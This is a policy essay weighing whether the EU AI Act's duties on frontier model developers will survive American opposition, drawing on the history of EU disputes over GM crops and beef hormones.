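Seven cases reveal very little about how often EU rules survive American opposition. Suppose the rules on beef hormones and GM crops count as having held, and the other five as having given way. If the cases were independent draws from all the EU rules Washington opposes, and every survival rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the true rate would have a 90% chance of lying between about 11% and 60%. That range is too wide to be much use, and the cases are not independent. The deforestation and due diligence rules both gave way to the same campaign for competitiveness. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* traces Europe's GMO rules to a broader change in the politics of risk regulation, so the beef and GM food outcomes may have the same cause.

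The two surviving rules are also very similar. Both kept a product out by default, attracted public attention, and had support from European businesses, so it is impossible to tell from them which of these features was necessary. The selection is skewed too, because lists of famous disputes mostly contain rules that the EU adopted and defended for a while, and rarely include proposals that it dropped early to avoid a fight with Washington.

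### Different lessons from the same history

Andrew Grotto's *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance* (2019) presents the GMO story as a warning. Grotto describes a long-awaited, mostly American technology that reaches the market with promises of longer life and less poverty. Most scientists and policymakers consider it safe, but some commentators warn of planet-wide catastrophe, and science fiction has long portrayed it as a villain. That description fitted AI in 2019 almost as well as it fitted GM crops.

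The likeness between AI and GM food has weakened since 2019. Europeans rejected GM food before they had any use for it, but they took up AI quickly. Warnings of AI catastrophe now come from the companies that build it as well as from outside commentators. A popular revolt that keeps a useful AI product out of Europe is therefore much less likely than it seemed then.

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, predicts in GeekWire that opposition to AI-written content will fade as opposition to GM food did. He argues that people stopped caring because they could not tell the products apart, GM seeds were cheaper for farmers to use, and voluntary labels served the worried minority. Weedkiller-tolerant soybeans grew from 17% of US soybean acreage in 1997 to 96% in 2025. When federal labelling rules took effect in 2022, researchers at Cornell found almost no change in what shoppers bought.

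Etzioni's account describes the United States better than Europe. Europeans' alarm about GMOs faded too, though probably less than the Eurobarometer figures he cites suggest. But the GMO laws and shops' refusal to stock GM food outlasted that alarm. His question, whether people will read AI text, also has little to do with whether a developer must test its model for dangerous abilities.

*Go Mobilize*, the 2023 study of the GM protests, treats them as a model for campaigners who want to restrain AI. Grotto's warning and the campaigners' hope both depend on the public rejecting AI as it rejected GM food, and so far it has not.

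Such disagreements are common with historical analogies. Guitton and colleagues caution that analogies blur concepts and stress some features of a technology over others. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. She found the analogy useful for supplying concepts, warning against approaches that had failed, and making radical proposals thinkable. None of these uses is prediction, and a forecast for the AI rules should rest more on how the EU makes decisions than on how closely AI models resemble genetically modified crops.

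### How AI differs from GM food

#### Safety

Scientific bodies have found approved GM food as safe as conventional food. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *GMOs in US vs. EU* (2015), American and European regulators look at similar data and generally reach the same conclusions. Aerni's *Politicizing the Precautionary Principle* (2019) accuses EU lawmakers of disregarding facts. By contrast, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) cites public warnings from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. American officials would find it hard to call safety duties "Luddite" when American developers describe the danger themselves.

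This makes the frontier AI rules somewhat more likely to last, but the other disputes suggest that the effect is small. The beef ban lasted for decades even though the science behind it was contested. The EU postponed its deforestation law twice, although hardly anyone disputes that farming destroys forests. Good evidence of a danger helps officials defend a rule, but it does not ensure that companies or voters would object if the rule were weakened.

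#### Products and conduct

GMO law kept products out of the EU market, while Article 55 of the AI Act governs how developers behave. The text of Article 55 is therefore more likely to survive, since the US government has few lost sales to complain about, but weak enforcement is also more likely, because few people would notice it. The record on data transfers fits both predictions.

Seeds are also easier to intercept than model files. A RAND report comparing AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering identifies the difference between physical and non-physical assets as one of three themes in governing them. Customs officers can test a shipload of maize, but nobody can inspect every copy of a model once its developer has published the weights. The EU therefore has its best chance to act while the developer still controls the model, which is also when outsiders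 know least about it.

*The Digital Gorilla* argues that AI systems are no longer tools but actors, whose effects people cannot fully predict or trace to one person. GM crops are a better comparison than most products in this respect, because their pollen also spreads without anyone deciding that it should. But the AI Act, unlike GMO law, might not cover trials before a product goes on sale, so this argument makes the Act look less likely to work, whether or not it lasts.

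#### Power and industry

Europe could tolerate losing its GM crop industry because the industry was small and food stayed cheap, so few Europeans noticed. ITIF's *Prospects for Transatlantic Cooperation in Biotech Policy* (2022) argues that burdensome rules made field trials almost impossible, drove academic laboratories out of the field and pushed companies to move most of their work to the Americas. Europe then became the world's largest importer of GM commodities, until China overtook it.

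European governments would not accept a similar loss in AI. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* lists 19 AI Factories and five planned "gigafactories" that the EU has announced to give European developers more computing power. It also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that Chinese AI providers will invest $70 billion in data centres in 2026. If a government believes that safety duties are slowing a national champion such as Mistral, it will want them loosened. In the beef dispute, the EU had the opposite incentive, because the ban protected its cattle farmers from foreign competition.

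Security concerns also give governments a reason to keep the rules. A defence ministry worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks benefits when the AI Office can demand test results from an American developer, and leniency would be hard to defend after a cyberattack on a hospital. On balance, though, AI's importance makes the rules less likely to last. Governments can study dangerous models through their own security agencies, and the AI Act leaves national security to them anyway, but they have no substitute for a strong AI industry.

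#### Speed

The beef dispute lasted two decades from the ban to the settlement, and any AI model at issue in a dispute that long would be obsolete well before it ended. But the airline rule lasted less than eleven months, and the EU rewrote the due-diligence law in a year. Rapid change in AI therefore protects the rules against litigation but not against a quick political retreat.

Speed also creates problems. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that Europe built its risk rules for an older kind of AI, systems that analyse large data sets, and that regulators should handle generative models case by case, according to their use. If so, lawmakers may eventually drop duties on the models themselves as a poor fit. Uuk, who helped shape the Act's provisions on systemic risk, disagrees in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation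 Matters*. He regards the addition of general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release as proof that the law can adapt.

Both may be right about different parts of the rules. A rule that the Commission can update without a new law is less likely to face repeal, but each revision is a chance to weaken it. The EU's list of six banned hormones needed almost no updating in more than three decades, so opponents had few occasions to reopen it. A threshold of 10^25 computing operations may need revising every few years, and companies will lobby over the number each time.
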